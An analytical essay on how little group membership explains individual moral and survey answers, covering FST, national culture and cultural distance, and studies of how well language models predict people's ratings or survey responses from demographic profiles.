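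The method works even if no one knows the populations in advance. Two people from the same population match at 58 of the 100 genes on average, and two people from different populations match at 42. A computer can therefore sort people into the two populations by comparing them in pairs.

Edwards also rejected a statement in the journal *Nature* that two people from one group are almost as different as two people from the entire world. His own example gives that statement some support. In it, two people from the same population differ at 42 genes on average, while two people drawn from the two populations combined differ at about 50. But this modest gap does not mean that nobody can tell the populations apart.

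Neither result determines how people should treat one another. Edwards warned against basing moral equality on biological similarity, because any difference researchers later found would become an argument for inequality.

### Fifty moral answers instead of one

The same arithmetic applies to moral questions. Suppose groups A and B answer 50 questions, each with a between-group share of 5%, and A has the higher average on all of them. If answers to different questions are unrelated within each group, the gap between the groups' average scores is 3.2 standard deviations, and guessing a person's group from all 50 answers would be right about 95% of the time.

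Real answers are related, because people who accept divorce, for example, are more likely to accept abortion too. Let *d* be the gap on one question, *k* the number of questions and *r* the correlation between any two answers within a group. The gap in average scores, measured in standard deviations of those scores, is then

**gap = d × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))**

The table shows how often the answers identify the right group in the 5% example.

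| Number of answers | Unrelated answers | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| 10 | 77% | 70% | 67% |
| 50 | 95% | 75% | 69% |
| 200 | over 99% | 76% | 69% |

Correlated answers identify a person's group less reliably than unrelated ones because each partly repeats the others. An unusually traditional member of B will resemble a member of A on many questions at once, so asking more questions doesn't correct the mistake of placing that person in A. If the correlation is *r*, any number of questions will give no more information than 1/*r* unrelated ones, which is ten when *r* is 0.1 and five when *r* is 0.2.

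Correlation between answers can also make it easier to identify a person's group, if the groups differ in an unusual combination of views. Suppose acceptance of divorce and acceptance of abortion have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, but A accepts divorce more than B does and abortion less. The two answers together identify a person's group 68% of the time, compared with 63% if the answers were uncorrelated within each group.

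Edwards's use of the word "correlation" can be confusing. He attributes the success of his method to correlations among genes, but in his example the genes are uncorrelated within each population. They are correlated, at 0.16, only when the two populations are combined, and this correlation results from the difference between the populations, since people from one tend to carry more of all the variants.

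### What carries over from genes to values

Many weak differences in values can together identify a person's group, at least when the groups are far apart. Desmet and colleagues could separate most Americans, Chinese and Zimbabweans using only their survey answers, but East and West Germans were much harder to tell apart.

But sorting people accurately by their moral answers is weaker evidence of a real group difference than sorting them accurately by their genes. If one country's translation makes 50 questions sound slightly harsher, people's answers may reveal which translation they read, even if people in both countries hold the same views. A habit of choosing extreme answers could have the same effect if it is more common in one country. Genetic variants don't depend on how a question is worded, and they don't change from week to week as moral answers often do.

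The direction of inference matters even more. Edwards wanted to infer a person's population from many genes, but people usually use group labels to infer a person's views. Fifty answers may identify someone as a member of A with 95% accuracy, but knowing that someone belongs to A reduces the squared error in guessing any one answer by only 5%. This also limits how much a user's group label can improve an AI model's guesses about that user's views.

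A label is more informative about a person's average over many questions than about their answer to any one. In the example with 50 unrelated answers, 72% of the variance in people's average scores lies between the groups. If the answers have a correlation of 0.2, the share falls to 20%. A group label may therefore indicate how traditional someone is in general while revealing little about their view of euthanasia.

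### Extreme views and group averages

A small difference between averages can produce a large imbalance among people with extreme views. About 3.8% of A's members are more than two standard deviations above the midpoint between the averages of A and B, compared with 1.3% of B's, so A has about three times as many. A has twice as many beyond one standard deviation, and about four and a half times as many beyond three.

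If only people with such strong views joined a campaign, about three quarters of the campaigners would come from A. Someone who saw only the campaign would greatly overestimate how far apart the two groups are, because more than 96% of A's members don't hold views that strong either.

These ratios depend heavily on the shape of the curves. If B's answers had a standard deviation 10% larger than A's, A would have only 1.8 times as many members beyond the threshold at two standard deviations. Survey scales that stop at 10 can't distinguish the most extreme people.

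Large samples also make group averages very reliable, even if the label explains little about individuals. Suppose a survey covers many countries and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.05. With *n* respondents per country, the reliability of the national averages is

**reliability = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)**

With 1,000 respondents per country, the national averages have a reliability of 0.98, which means that if researchers repeated the survey with new samples, the two sets of averages would have a correlation of about 0.98. The reliability would be 0.84 with 100 respondents per country and only 0.34 with ten. Even if the ICC were 0.005, 1,000 respondents per country would give a reliability of 0.83.

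A survey can rank countries consistently on a value even though almost all the disagreement is between people in the same country. A consistent ranking can still be wrong, because translation errors don't average out.

### The case for national culture

Some researchers argue that a small country share is no evidence against national culture. Fischer and Schwartz had found little support for the idea that a national culture consists of meanings its members share. Schwartz responded in 2014 by proposing that culture is a system of normative values rather than agreement among individuals. This system exists outside any one person and underlies a society's institutions. People are exposed to it throughout their lives but respond to it differently.

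On Schwartz's view, the average of people's own values is only an indirect sign of the culture around them. A school system that ranks pupils by examination, for instance, may reflect the value their culture places on competition even if half the parents dislike it. The parents' disagreement wouldn't show that their country has no culture, just as disagreement about a law doesn't show that the law doesn't exist.

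Akaliyski and colleagues argue that focusing on individual differences contradicts the concept of culture, because culture is collective by definition. They compare a nation to a gravitational field that draws people towards a central tendency, although subcultures and other forces also act on them. They find this centre by averaging, which they call the "miracle of aggregation".

Averaging reveals a group's centre, but not how strongly that centre influences any member. The reliability would be 0.98 whether the other 95% of the variance came from careless answers or from deeply held convictions. If culture is defined as collective, disagreement among individuals can't disprove its existence, but a reliable national average still doesn't show that culture shapes individuals.

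The comparison with gravity also suggests that compatriots should cluster around their national average. But if 5% of the variance lies between countries, the standard deviation within a country is still 97% of that in the whole population, so compatriots are hardly closer together than people in general. Akaliyski and colleagues could reply that people might be far more spread out without shared institutions. They could also say that many nations pull people towards similar values, which would make the between-country share small even if each pull were strong. The share alone can't rule out either possibility.

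### Cultural distance and cooperation

Researchers who study cultural evolution have another reason to care about small shares. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath used FST in 2009 to ask whether competition between groups could spread cooperative behaviour that is costly to individuals. A group of cooperators may outcompete other groups, but within each group, people who don't cooperate avoid the cost. For the behaviour to spread, its net benefit to the group, relative to its cost to the individual, must be greater than

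**(1 − FST) / FST**

This condition is easier to meet when people differ more between groups. Bell and colleagues calculated cultural FST between neighbouring countries from the World Values Survey and compared it with genetic FST. Khan reports in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* that the median FST values gave a threshold of 14.15 for culture and 311.5 for genes. These thresholds correspond to FST values of about 6.6% and 0.3%. A cultural FST of only 5% would give a threshold of 19, still far below the genetic one.

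One reason for the contrast is that migrants bring their genes with them but may adopt the customs of their new country. Migration therefore reduces genetic differences faster than cultural ones. Bell and colleagues caution that modern nations may not resemble the groups in which humans evolved.

The condition also assumes that cooperation has a fixed cost and benefit. Beheim and Bell point out that the payoff from many customs depends on how many people follow them, as with driving on the left or the right. In some realistic cases of this kind, a higher FST can make it harder for a beneficial custom to spread.

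Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, looked for a link between cultural distance and cooperation among herders in northern Kenya. They asked 759 people from four ethnic groups about 49 social norms on subjects such as raiding, punishment and family life. FST ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between ethnic groups, but only from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territorial sections within the same ethnic group.

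Participants also judged stories in which a character could help or harm someone from another group. An increase in FST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted probability that a participant would endorse cooperation. This result, like the link between civil war and the overlap of ethnicity with values, suggests that group differences can matter even when most variation is within groups.

Cultural distance may not be the cause, however. It was so closely correlated with geographic distance (0.93) that their effects are hard to separate, although Handley and Mathew found no significant effect of geography in a model that included both. Alliances also matter. The Rendille, a small and militarily weak group, endorsed cooperation with the neighbouring Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, even though the other clan was culturally closer.

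### Cultural distance between countries

In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (2020), Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues calculated cultural FST for pairs of countries, using the answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries to the World Values Survey from 2005 to 2014. They combined answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" to reduce the effect of extreme answering, then calculated FST for each question and averaged the results. The table shows some of the resulting distances from the United States. The last column expresses each distance as a yes-or-no question on which the two countries lean equally in opposite directions.

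| Country | Cultural FST from the United States | Equivalent split on one question |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 58% and 42% |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 61% and 39% |
| Japan | 0.115 | 67% and 33% |
| China | 0.150 | 69% and 31% |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 74% and 26% |

The distance between the United States and China is close to the 16% between the populations in Edwards's example. All the distances from the United States and from China are below 0.3. Muthukrishna and colleagues take this as a sign that people in different cultures have more in common than not.

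The true shares may be even smaller. For categorical answers, the paper's formula divides by the number of countries minus one, which doubles the variance between two countries. Two countries with unanimous and opposite answers would score 2, although the paper gives 1 as the maximum. If the published distances come from this formula, the between-group share for the United States and China is about 7.5%, equivalent to a yes-or-no question on which 64% of one country and 36% of the other say yes.

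Two countries at a similar distance from the United States can be far from each other. Colombia's distance from the United States is 0.102 and Sweden's is 0.115, but their distance from each other is 0.261.

Muthukrishna and colleagues also measured the average distance between regions within large populations. It was 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. Their description of the United States as relatively homogeneous applies only to differences between its regions. A distance of 0.01 means that almost all the variation is among people in the same region, who can still disagree sharply along party lines.

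Countries whose values are further from those of the United States tend to have fewer voluntary blood donations per person (a correlation of −0.50 across 65 countries) and to score lower on Hofstede's measure of individualism (−0.51). We can therefore learn about whole societies from national averages even when differences between countries account for only a small share of the variation among individuals. But richer countries may have both more American values and better blood services, so the correlation with donations doesn't show that values affect them.

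### The ecological fallacy

Differences between group averages are misleading when people apply them to individuals, an error called the ecological fallacy. In the 5% example, A's average is higher than B's, but a randomly chosen member of A gives a higher answer than a randomly chosen member of B only 63% of the time. Also, 41% of A's members are closer to B's average than to their own group's.

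Researchers can make the same mistake when they assign a national score to a particular sample. *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World*, a review of research on organisations, uses each country's cultural distance from the United States to indicate how Western its samples are. This is a reasonable way to describe which countries researchers have studied, but it doesn't show how close the people in a given sample are to Americans. Engineers at a multinational company in Cairo, for example, may not hold typical Egyptian views.

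Another form of the fallacy concerns the relationship between two attitudes. If both have the same between-group share, then

**correlation among all individuals = share × correlation between group averages + (1 − share) × correlation within groups**

Suppose country accounts for 5% of the variance in both religiousness and opposition to divorce, and the national averages of the two are perfectly correlated. If the two attitudes are unrelated within every country, their correlation among all individuals is only 0.05. If their correlation within countries is −0.2, the correlation among all individuals is −0.14, so more religious people would tend to oppose divorce less even though more religious countries would oppose it more.

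The blood donation figures have the same limitation. Even if they reflected an effect of national values, they wouldn't show that Egyptians with more American views donate more blood than other Egyptians.

Disagreement within groups doesn't show that the groups are the same, or that their differences have no consequences. Lewontin found that most human genetic variation is within populations, but that doesn't mean populations are indistinguishable. Similarly, if differences between countries account for only 5% of the variation in moral views, national averages can still be reliable and can still predict what happens in a society.

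Defenders of national culture can show that countries differ in ways that surveys measure consistently, while their critics can show that these differences do little to predict most individuals' answers. The two sides directly disagree only about how much a national culture shapes the people who live in it. Neither the reliability of country averages nor the small share of variation that lies between countries can settle that question. Following migrants over time would be more informative, because it would show whether their values move towards the average of their new country.

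## What does a model gain from being told a person's group?

A group label can improve a model's guess about one person's answer only slightly, because people in the same group still disagree. It can improve a guess about the group's average answer much more. Personal profiles also improve models' estimates for a whole population, but much of that improvement occurs no matter which profiles the models receive.

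### The limit for one person's answer

Suppose a model has to guess how someone rated a text. Without a group label, its best guess is everyone's average rating of that text. With a label, the best guess is the group's average, and using it reduces the average squared error by the between-group share, as in the eight-person example. With *s* for that share, this gives two limits:

**smallest squared error with the label = (1 − s) × smallest squared error without it**

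**highest correlation between guesses and answers = √s**

The second limit follows from the first, because the best guesses are the group averages. Their variance and their covariance with the answers both equal *s* times the total variance. Dividing that covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation of √*s*.

| Between-group share | Fall in squared error | Fall in typical error | Highest correlation |
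|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 10% | 5.1% | 0.32 |
| 22% | 22% | 11.7% | 0.47 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. With a share of 5%, a typical error of 1.20 points on a five-point scale would fall to 1.17. The last row uses the share for party and Americans' views on abortion.

These limits don't depend on how capable the model is. A better model may estimate the group averages more accurately, but it can't infer from a label how one member differs from the rest.

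For yes-or-no answers, a label may not change the best guess. If 90% of one group and 60% of another say yes, the between-group share is 12%, but the best guess is yes for everyone with or without the label, and it is right 75% of the time. A label is more useful when answers overall are split nearly evenly. A share of 5% could then mean that 61% of one group and 39% of the other say yes, and the label would raise accuracy from 50% to 61%.

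Random error in people's answers limits how well any information about them can predict those answers. If an answer has a reliability of 0.66, even perfect knowledge of someone's stable opinion would leave about a third of the variance unexplained. A group label that explains 5% of the total variance would then explain about 8% of the predictable variance.

### Which share sets the limit

The between-group share has to be calculated within items, because a model already has the text as input. It also has to include the group-by-item interaction, because a model may be able to predict that a group objects to one text and not another. In the earlier example of a crossed model, groups' general levels accounted for 2% of all variance, which would imply a maximum correlation of 0.14. Within an item, groups accounted for 14% of the variance once the interaction was included, so the true maximum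 is 0.37.

Labels can also explain more in combination than they do separately. Suppose young liberals and older conservatives give a text an average rating of 2, while older liberals and young conservatives give it a 4. If the four groups are equal in size, neither age nor politics explains any of the variance in ratings by itself. But if the variance within each group is 4, the two labels together explain 20% of the total.

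Published shares rarely meet all these conditions. Hu and Collier's regressions, for example, leave out interactions, so their shares may be too low.

The limits also assume that the model already predicts each item's average rating correctly, but real models often get it wrong. A profile can therefore improve a model's answers by changing how the model rates the text, even if the model learns nothing about the person's group.

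### Prompting a model with a profile

Persona prompting means describing a person's characteristics in the text given to a language model. Hu and Collier tested it on 600 sampled instances from each of four datasets, asking models to predict individual ratings with and without the annotator's profile. The table shows the average change across six of the larger models, all from 2023. R squared is the squared correlation between the model's predictions and people's ratings.

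| Ratings | Share explained by labels in the sample | Change in R squared | Change in average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of tweets | 3% | +0.06 | −0.14 |
| Toxicity of social media posts | 20% | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Politeness of emails | 3% | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Irony (yes or no) | 9% | +0.01 | – |

These gains were small and inconsistent, though some were statistically significant. GPT-4, the most accurate model overall, improved on irony, but its average error rose slightly on the other three tasks.

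Much of the improvement had little to do with telling people apart. When models rated the toxicity of social media posts, their average error fell by 0.22 points while R squared hardly changed. The profiles apparently moved the models' ratings closer to the general human level without helping them predict which people would give higher ratings. For the toxicity of tweets, profiles raised Llama-2-70b's R squared from 0.17 to 0.40. Labels explained only 3% of the variance, so most of that gain must have come from better judgement of the tweets or better use of the rating scale.

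Hu and Collier also found that profiles helped most when annotators disagreed often but only slightly, as with ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Profiles helped less when ratings ran from 0 to 4, perhaps because a model's usual answer would have had to change a lot.

The gains were larger on survey questions that labels predict well. Hu and Collier took 21 questions from the 2012 American National Election Studies and answers from 600 people. They paired each question with two sets of personal characteristics, which made 42 tests. For each test, they fitted a regression to the human answers to measure how much of the variance the characteristics explained. The fuller set explained 66% of the variance in approval of the president's handling of the economy and 33% in views on same-sex marriage.

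The models did better with persona prompting when the regressions explained more of the variance. When a regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models often explained almost none. No model did better than the regressions, but one of the best, Tulu-2-dpo-70b, captured 81% of the variance that the regressions explained, without any training on the survey answers.

Chance may account for part of that failure. If the researchers scored each regression on the same 600 people they used to fit it, 30 meaningless predictors would have explained about 5% of the variance. A model that hadn't seen the answers could not reproduce that 5%. Still, most datasets of rated texts have label shares below 10%, where the evidence for persona prompting is weak.

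### Training a model on people's ratings

A model might use labels better if it learned from examples how different groups rate texts. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this with 147,297 annotations from five tasks: rating the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. They trained the model Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from one of four inputs:

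- the text alone
- the text and the annotator's age, gender, race and education
- the text and a number that identified the annotator
- the text, the attributes and the number

The researchers ran two kinds of test, repeating each 30 times from different random starting points. In one, the texts were new, but the model had learned from other ratings by the same annotators. Giving the model the annotators' attributes improved its predictions in all five tasks, and giving it their identifying numbers improved them much more. Giving it both was not substantially different from giving it the numbers alone.

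In the other test, the annotators were new to the model, and neither their attributes nor their numbers gave more than a negligible improvement over the text alone. A number can't help the model with an annotator it hasn't seen, but attributes should help if the model has learned how groups differ.

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model had used annotators' attributes to identify individuals. In the intimacy data, for example, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high school education or less. Training on ratings with his profile teaches the model his own rating habits, and the test includes his ratings of new texts. Ratings with the women's profile mix the habits of 16 people.

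To check this, the researchers compared annotators whose combination of attributes was unique with those who had the most common combinations. Attributes helped most for annotators with unique combinations and gave no consistent or substantial gain for those with common ones. This is strong evidence that the attributes worked mainly as identifiers. Orlikowski and colleagues also mention the possibility that people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their ratings more.

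Knowing who an annotator is helps more than knowing their demographics, as the prediction limit would suggest. In POPQUORN, one of the five datasets, differences between annotators' personal baselines account for about 24% of the variance in offensiveness ratings of the same text, while demographic labels explain about 4%. Predictions based on an annotator's baseline can therefore reach a correlation of up to 0.49 with the ratings, compared with 0.20 for predictions based on the labels.

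Group labels may still contain information despite the failure with new annotators. For offensiveness, the model was trained on 183 people and tested on 53 others, too few to reliably detect a 4% fall in squared error. All the annotators lived in the United States, and the attributes left out religion and politics, which can divide people more than age or gender does. Results also differ between studies. Orlikowski and colleagues note that in a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues, demographics improved predictions while identifiers made them worse.

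Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, looked for conditions that might explain such mixed results in hate speech datasets. Demographics were more useful when annotators agreed about the training texts but disagreed about the test texts, when training data was plentiful, and when similar annotators appeared in both sets. Disagreement in the training data makes it harder to learn how demographics relate to ratings, while disagreement in the test data leaves more for demographics to explain. Cai and Zafarani therefore built a model that relies mainly on the text and lets demographics adjust its prediction mostly when the text leaves it uncertain. The model improved mostly on disputed texts and on cases where its confidence was low.

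### Why averages show what individual predictions hide

A label that barely improves predictions for individuals can greatly improve predictions of a group's average. Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing each judgement into three parts:

**one person's judgement = baseline for the text + shift for the person's demographic profile + individual residual**

Demographics can help with the shift but not with the residual. When a researcher averages the judgements of *n* people, the residuals partly cancel out. If they have a variance of σ² and are independent of each other and of the model's predictions, then

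**expected squared error = error in predicting the systematic part + σ²/n**

Suppose a model knows the baseline for a yes-or-no question. Suppose also that ignoring a certain group's shift from that baseline adds 0.01 to the model's squared error, and that σ² is 0.19. The table shows the error in predicting the average answer of *n* members of that group.

| People averaged | Error without the label | Error with the label | Reduction |
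|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.019 | 34% |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 84% |

The group label removes the same 0.01 each time. As Wang and colleagues point out, averaging makes the contribution of demographics easier to see but doesn't make them more informative.

Their data fit this explanation. Among ratings of the same item, no single label explained more than 6.2% of the variation in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. The highest of these shares corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. They corrected these figures for bias. They did not estimate how much combinations of labels explained, because too few people shared each combination, so a full profile could explain more. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

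Wang and colleagues then tested nine prompted models and four that they trained. Each model predicted whether a given annotator would find a text offensive. It received the text alone, the text and a demographic profile, or both with an instruction to reason about the profile. Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on offensive and inoffensive ratings, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Measure | Text alone | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
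|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, balanced accuracy (prompted) | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| Individuals, balanced accuracy (trained) | 58.3% | 58.0% | 56.5% |
| Group averages, squared error (prompted) | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Group averages, squared error (trained) | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Population averages, squared error (prompted) | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| Population averages, squared error (trained) | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

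Profiles made almost no difference for individuals, but they significantly reduced the error for groups and for the population as a whole.

Across a population, some groups' shifts are positive and others negative, so they largely cancel out. A model that already had the baseline for each text would gain almost nothing from group labels.

Part of the gain probably comes from how the researchers calculated the averages. The trained models always give their most probable answer. Without a profile, a model gives the same yes or no for every annotator of a text, so its estimate for the population is either 0% or 100%. Suppose 30% of people find a text offensive. A model that answers no for everyone has a squared error of 0.09. If profiles lead it to answer yes for 20% of the annotators, the error falls to 0.01, even if it picks the wrong people.

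Profiles also improved the models' direct estimates of what proportion of a broad pool of people would find a text offensive. For prompted models, the squared error fell from 0.067 with the text alone to 0.061 with a profile and 0.059 with reasoning. Averaging a model's estimates for different annotators of the same text reduced the error further, to about 0.05. Without profiles, the models too often predicted that hardly anyone would be offended. Their estimates were below 10% for 37% of the texts, compared with 27% with profiles, while the true proportion was below 10% for 17% of the texts.

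### Reasoning about the group

A model given a person's profile may not use it. Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether each annotator would find the text more offensive than the broad pool would, less offensive or about the same. Given only a profile, the models nearly always answered "about the same".

Models instructed to reason first had to write whether the annotator's group would read a particular text differently, and why. Their answers then matched the groups' general tendencies better. Prompted models could also detect some group-by-item interactions, but they were less than 4 percentage points better than chance at predicting the direction of those interactions.

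Reasoning reduced the population error of the trained models' final predictions from 0.095 to 0.075, but it did not reduce the error for group averages, and it lowered the trained models' accuracy for individuals.

One reason may be that models don't consistently act on their own reasoning. In another test on POPQUORN, the researchers replaced two models' estimates with the true proportion offended and the annotator's true departure from the majority. Those two facts almost completely determine the annotator's answer, but the models' F1 scores (a 0-to-1 measure of how well they identified offensive ratings) rose only from 0.47 to 0.60 and from 0.46 to 0.56.

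Reasoning can also introduce stereotypes. In one example, a model correctly predicted that a Canadian annotator would object to a post about Canadians, but it also suggested that women are more sensitive to some kinds of offensiveness.

### Survey questions with varied answers

Profiles seem to help most on survey questions that divide people. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on four surveys from the United States and Germany. From each survey, it used ten questions whose answers varied little and ten whose answers varied a lot. The low-variation questions included whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, and the high-variation questions included whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong.

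The researchers gave the models a profile of each respondent with five attributes and measured how close the predicted distribution of answers came to the real one. The profiles improved predictions on questions where answers varied but worsened them on questions where nearly everyone agreed. A model's usual answer tends to be the majority's, so when nearly everyone agrees, repeating that answer works well and a profile can only lead the model away from it.

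Models did best when given attributes that correlated strongly with the answers in the survey data, and worse when asked to choose the attributes themselves. Every method supplied five attributes, so the number of attributes can't explain these differences. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding more attributes can reduce a model's agreement with human ratings.

These results are weak evidence about ordinary group labels, because the attributes could include attitudes and behaviour. Someone's views on divorce, for instance, may predict their view of homosexuality much better than their age does. Fröhling and colleagues also scored only the distribution for the whole population, which a model could get right while giving the wrong answer for most individuals.

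### One answer, a group's average and the spread of opinion

A group label helps little in predicting one person's answer unless the question divides groups strongly, as abortion divides American parties. A few of the person's own answers can make the label nearly redundant. In *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of models that simulate survey respondents, demographics added little once a model had seen eight of a respondent's answers, and less as it saw more. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) found something similar for verdicts on people's behaviour. Demographics were the most useful facts people had disclosed about themselves, but five of a person's comments on similar cases were more useful.

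Disagreement among members doesn't prevent a model from predicting a large group's average, because individual differences cancel out. A label could in principle account for the whole difference between groups, so the main limit is how much the model knows about them. In the audit's Pew data, profiles raised the median share of real group differences that models reproduced from 22.6% to 41.8%, and only the respondent's own profile produced this kind of gain. But the benchmark method gained five to six times as much from the same profiles, so the models missed much of the information available from the labels. Models may also oversimplify some groups. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found this for nonbinary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic people.

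Group averages can be good guesses about individuals, but they understate **the spread of answers in a population**. If a model gives everyone their group's average, the variance of its answers is only *s* times the real variance. With a share of 5%, the standard deviation would be 22% of the real one.

A model can restore the spread by drawing each person's answer at random from the answers in their group. But this doubles the squared error for individuals, from (1 − *s*) to 2 × (1 − *s*) times the total variance, because the model's draw and the person's answer each vary around the group's average. Developers therefore have to choose between predicting each person as accurately as possible and reproducing the population's spread of answers.

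A model can also get the overall percentage nearly right while being badly wrong about each group. For example, 71% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats call abortion wrong. A model that gave everyone their party's most common answer would produce 100% and 0%. If the parties were equal in size, its total would be 50%, close to the true 47.5%, but it would show no disagreement within either party and more than double the gap between them.

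The models in the audit had trouble matching even the overall distribution of answers. When they received only respondents' other answers, between 22% and 51% of their predictions, depending on the model, would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with about 2% for the benchmark method. Adding demographics helped little, and much of that small improvement remained when the models received another person's demographic profile.

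## When should a model be conditioned on group membership, and what are the alternatives?

Conditioning a model on group membership makes sense when developers want the group's average view or know nothing else about a person. Otherwise, a few of a person's own judgements usually predict their other views better than their group does. Current models also tend to understate differences within groups or overstate differences between them when given group labels.

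### Members who are too alike

*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared people's answers with those of models told to speak as members of a group. The study had 3,200 participants in the United States and covered 16 identities, such as Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. For each identity and question, it compared 100 free-text answers from people with 100 from each of four models released in 2023.

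By nearly every measure, the models' answers were less varied than people's. When the researchers sorted the answers onto a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 usually covered only three points. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

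The models also tended to describe some groups the way outsiders do. The researchers asked people to answer as members of groups they didn't belong to, then checked whether the models' answers were closer to these imitations or to members' own answers. When the question was what life is like for the group in America, the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, and in 23 of 24 for White people. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The effect did not appear when the task was judging whether texts were toxic, because identity made little difference to those answers.

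Newer models still understate how much people differ. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) have updated their study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, with Claude Opus 5.5, a much more recent model. When it received only demographic profiles, the standard deviation of its answers was 70% as large as among the real people.

When a model understates the variation within groups, the between-group share rises even if every group average is correct. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) cites replications of human studies in which GPT-4's standard deviation within groups was 45% too low and Claude's was 52% too low. Errors of that size would raise a true between-group share of 5% to about 15% and 18%, respectively.

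### Groups that are too far apart

Models can also exaggerate the differences between group averages. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic profiles of respondents to the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. They then compared how much of the variation in the models' answers and in people's answers lay between groups (eta squared). Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the share was about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models.

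These cases are extreme, and across the American questions the median excess was only 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. Chance probably explains part of that excess, because the models answered for only about 100 respondents per question, while the human shares come from the full survey. With 100 people in seven groups, chance alone produces an average between-group share of 6%, but it can't explain a rise from 10% to more than 60%.

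Park and colleagues found similar exaggeration in a larger sample. The average correlation between people's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26, but it was 0.57 in simulations based on demographic profiles.

### Comparing a model's share with people's

A between-group share that is too high doesn't show which of the two distortions is responsible. In this invented example, both models have a share of 20%. The variances are percentages of the total variance in people's answers.

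| | Variance between groups | Variance within groups | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Model that makes members too alike | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Model that places groups too far apart | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Researchers should therefore compare the model with the human sample on between-group and within-group variance, as well as on the between-group share. The model should answer the same questions for the same number of simulated respondents, so that chance inflates both shares equally.

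In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) made this kind of comparison using data from 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey. They gave two models a profile of each respondent and asked them 15 questions on subjects such as immigration, religion and obedience. Each profile had 31 attributes, including country, age and 21 answers about personal values, so it contained much more than group labels. The first two columns of figures again show percentages of the total variance in people's answers.

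| | Explained by the profile | Not explained | Profile's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.2 | 80.8 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7 | 25.5 | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.8 | 14.7 | 73% |

The shares are averages over the 15 questions, so they don't exactly match the other two columns. Both models show both distortions. The variance explained by the profile was 3.2 times the human figure for Gemini and 2.4 times for GPT-5-mini, so their average answers for different profiles were about 1.8 and 1.6 times as spread out as people's. The variation that profiles don't explain was only about a third of the human figure for Gemini and a fifth for GPT-5-mini. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question again didn't restore the missing variation, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the unexplained variation among people.

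Some of the unexplained variation among people is random error. But even if error made up half of the total variance, the profile would explain only 38% of people's stable variation, which is still far below 70%.

A high between-group share can be acceptable if the aim is to predict individuals. A model that always gave the best guess would predict the same answer for everyone with the same profile, so its share would be 100%. The variance explained by the profile would then match the human figure of 19.2, but both models far exceeded that figure. Their answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the matched individuals, although the profiles allow a correlation of about 0.44.

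### How the model learns the label

The effect of a group label depends on how a model receives it. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested six cues to a user's gender, race or age with seven models. The tasks included answering medical and legal questions and judging whether the writers of Reddit posts were at fault in a conflict. The tests covered 24 combinations of a task and a characteristic.

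Putting a name typical of a group in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) led to significant differences between groups in only one of the 24 combinations. Earlier conversations written by people from the group led to differences in nine, and explicit statements of the user's group led to differences in 20. For example, older users received salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher and more frequent advice to see a doctor, but only when the prompt stated their age.

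A test that uses explicit labels may therefore overstate how differently a model treats people in ordinary use. Even the nine differences from real conversations may not all be due to group membership, since the researchers used only five conversations per group and did not control for what the conversations were about. On the Reddit posts, any cue to the user's identity made the models agree less often with the forum's verdict, by up to seven percentage points.

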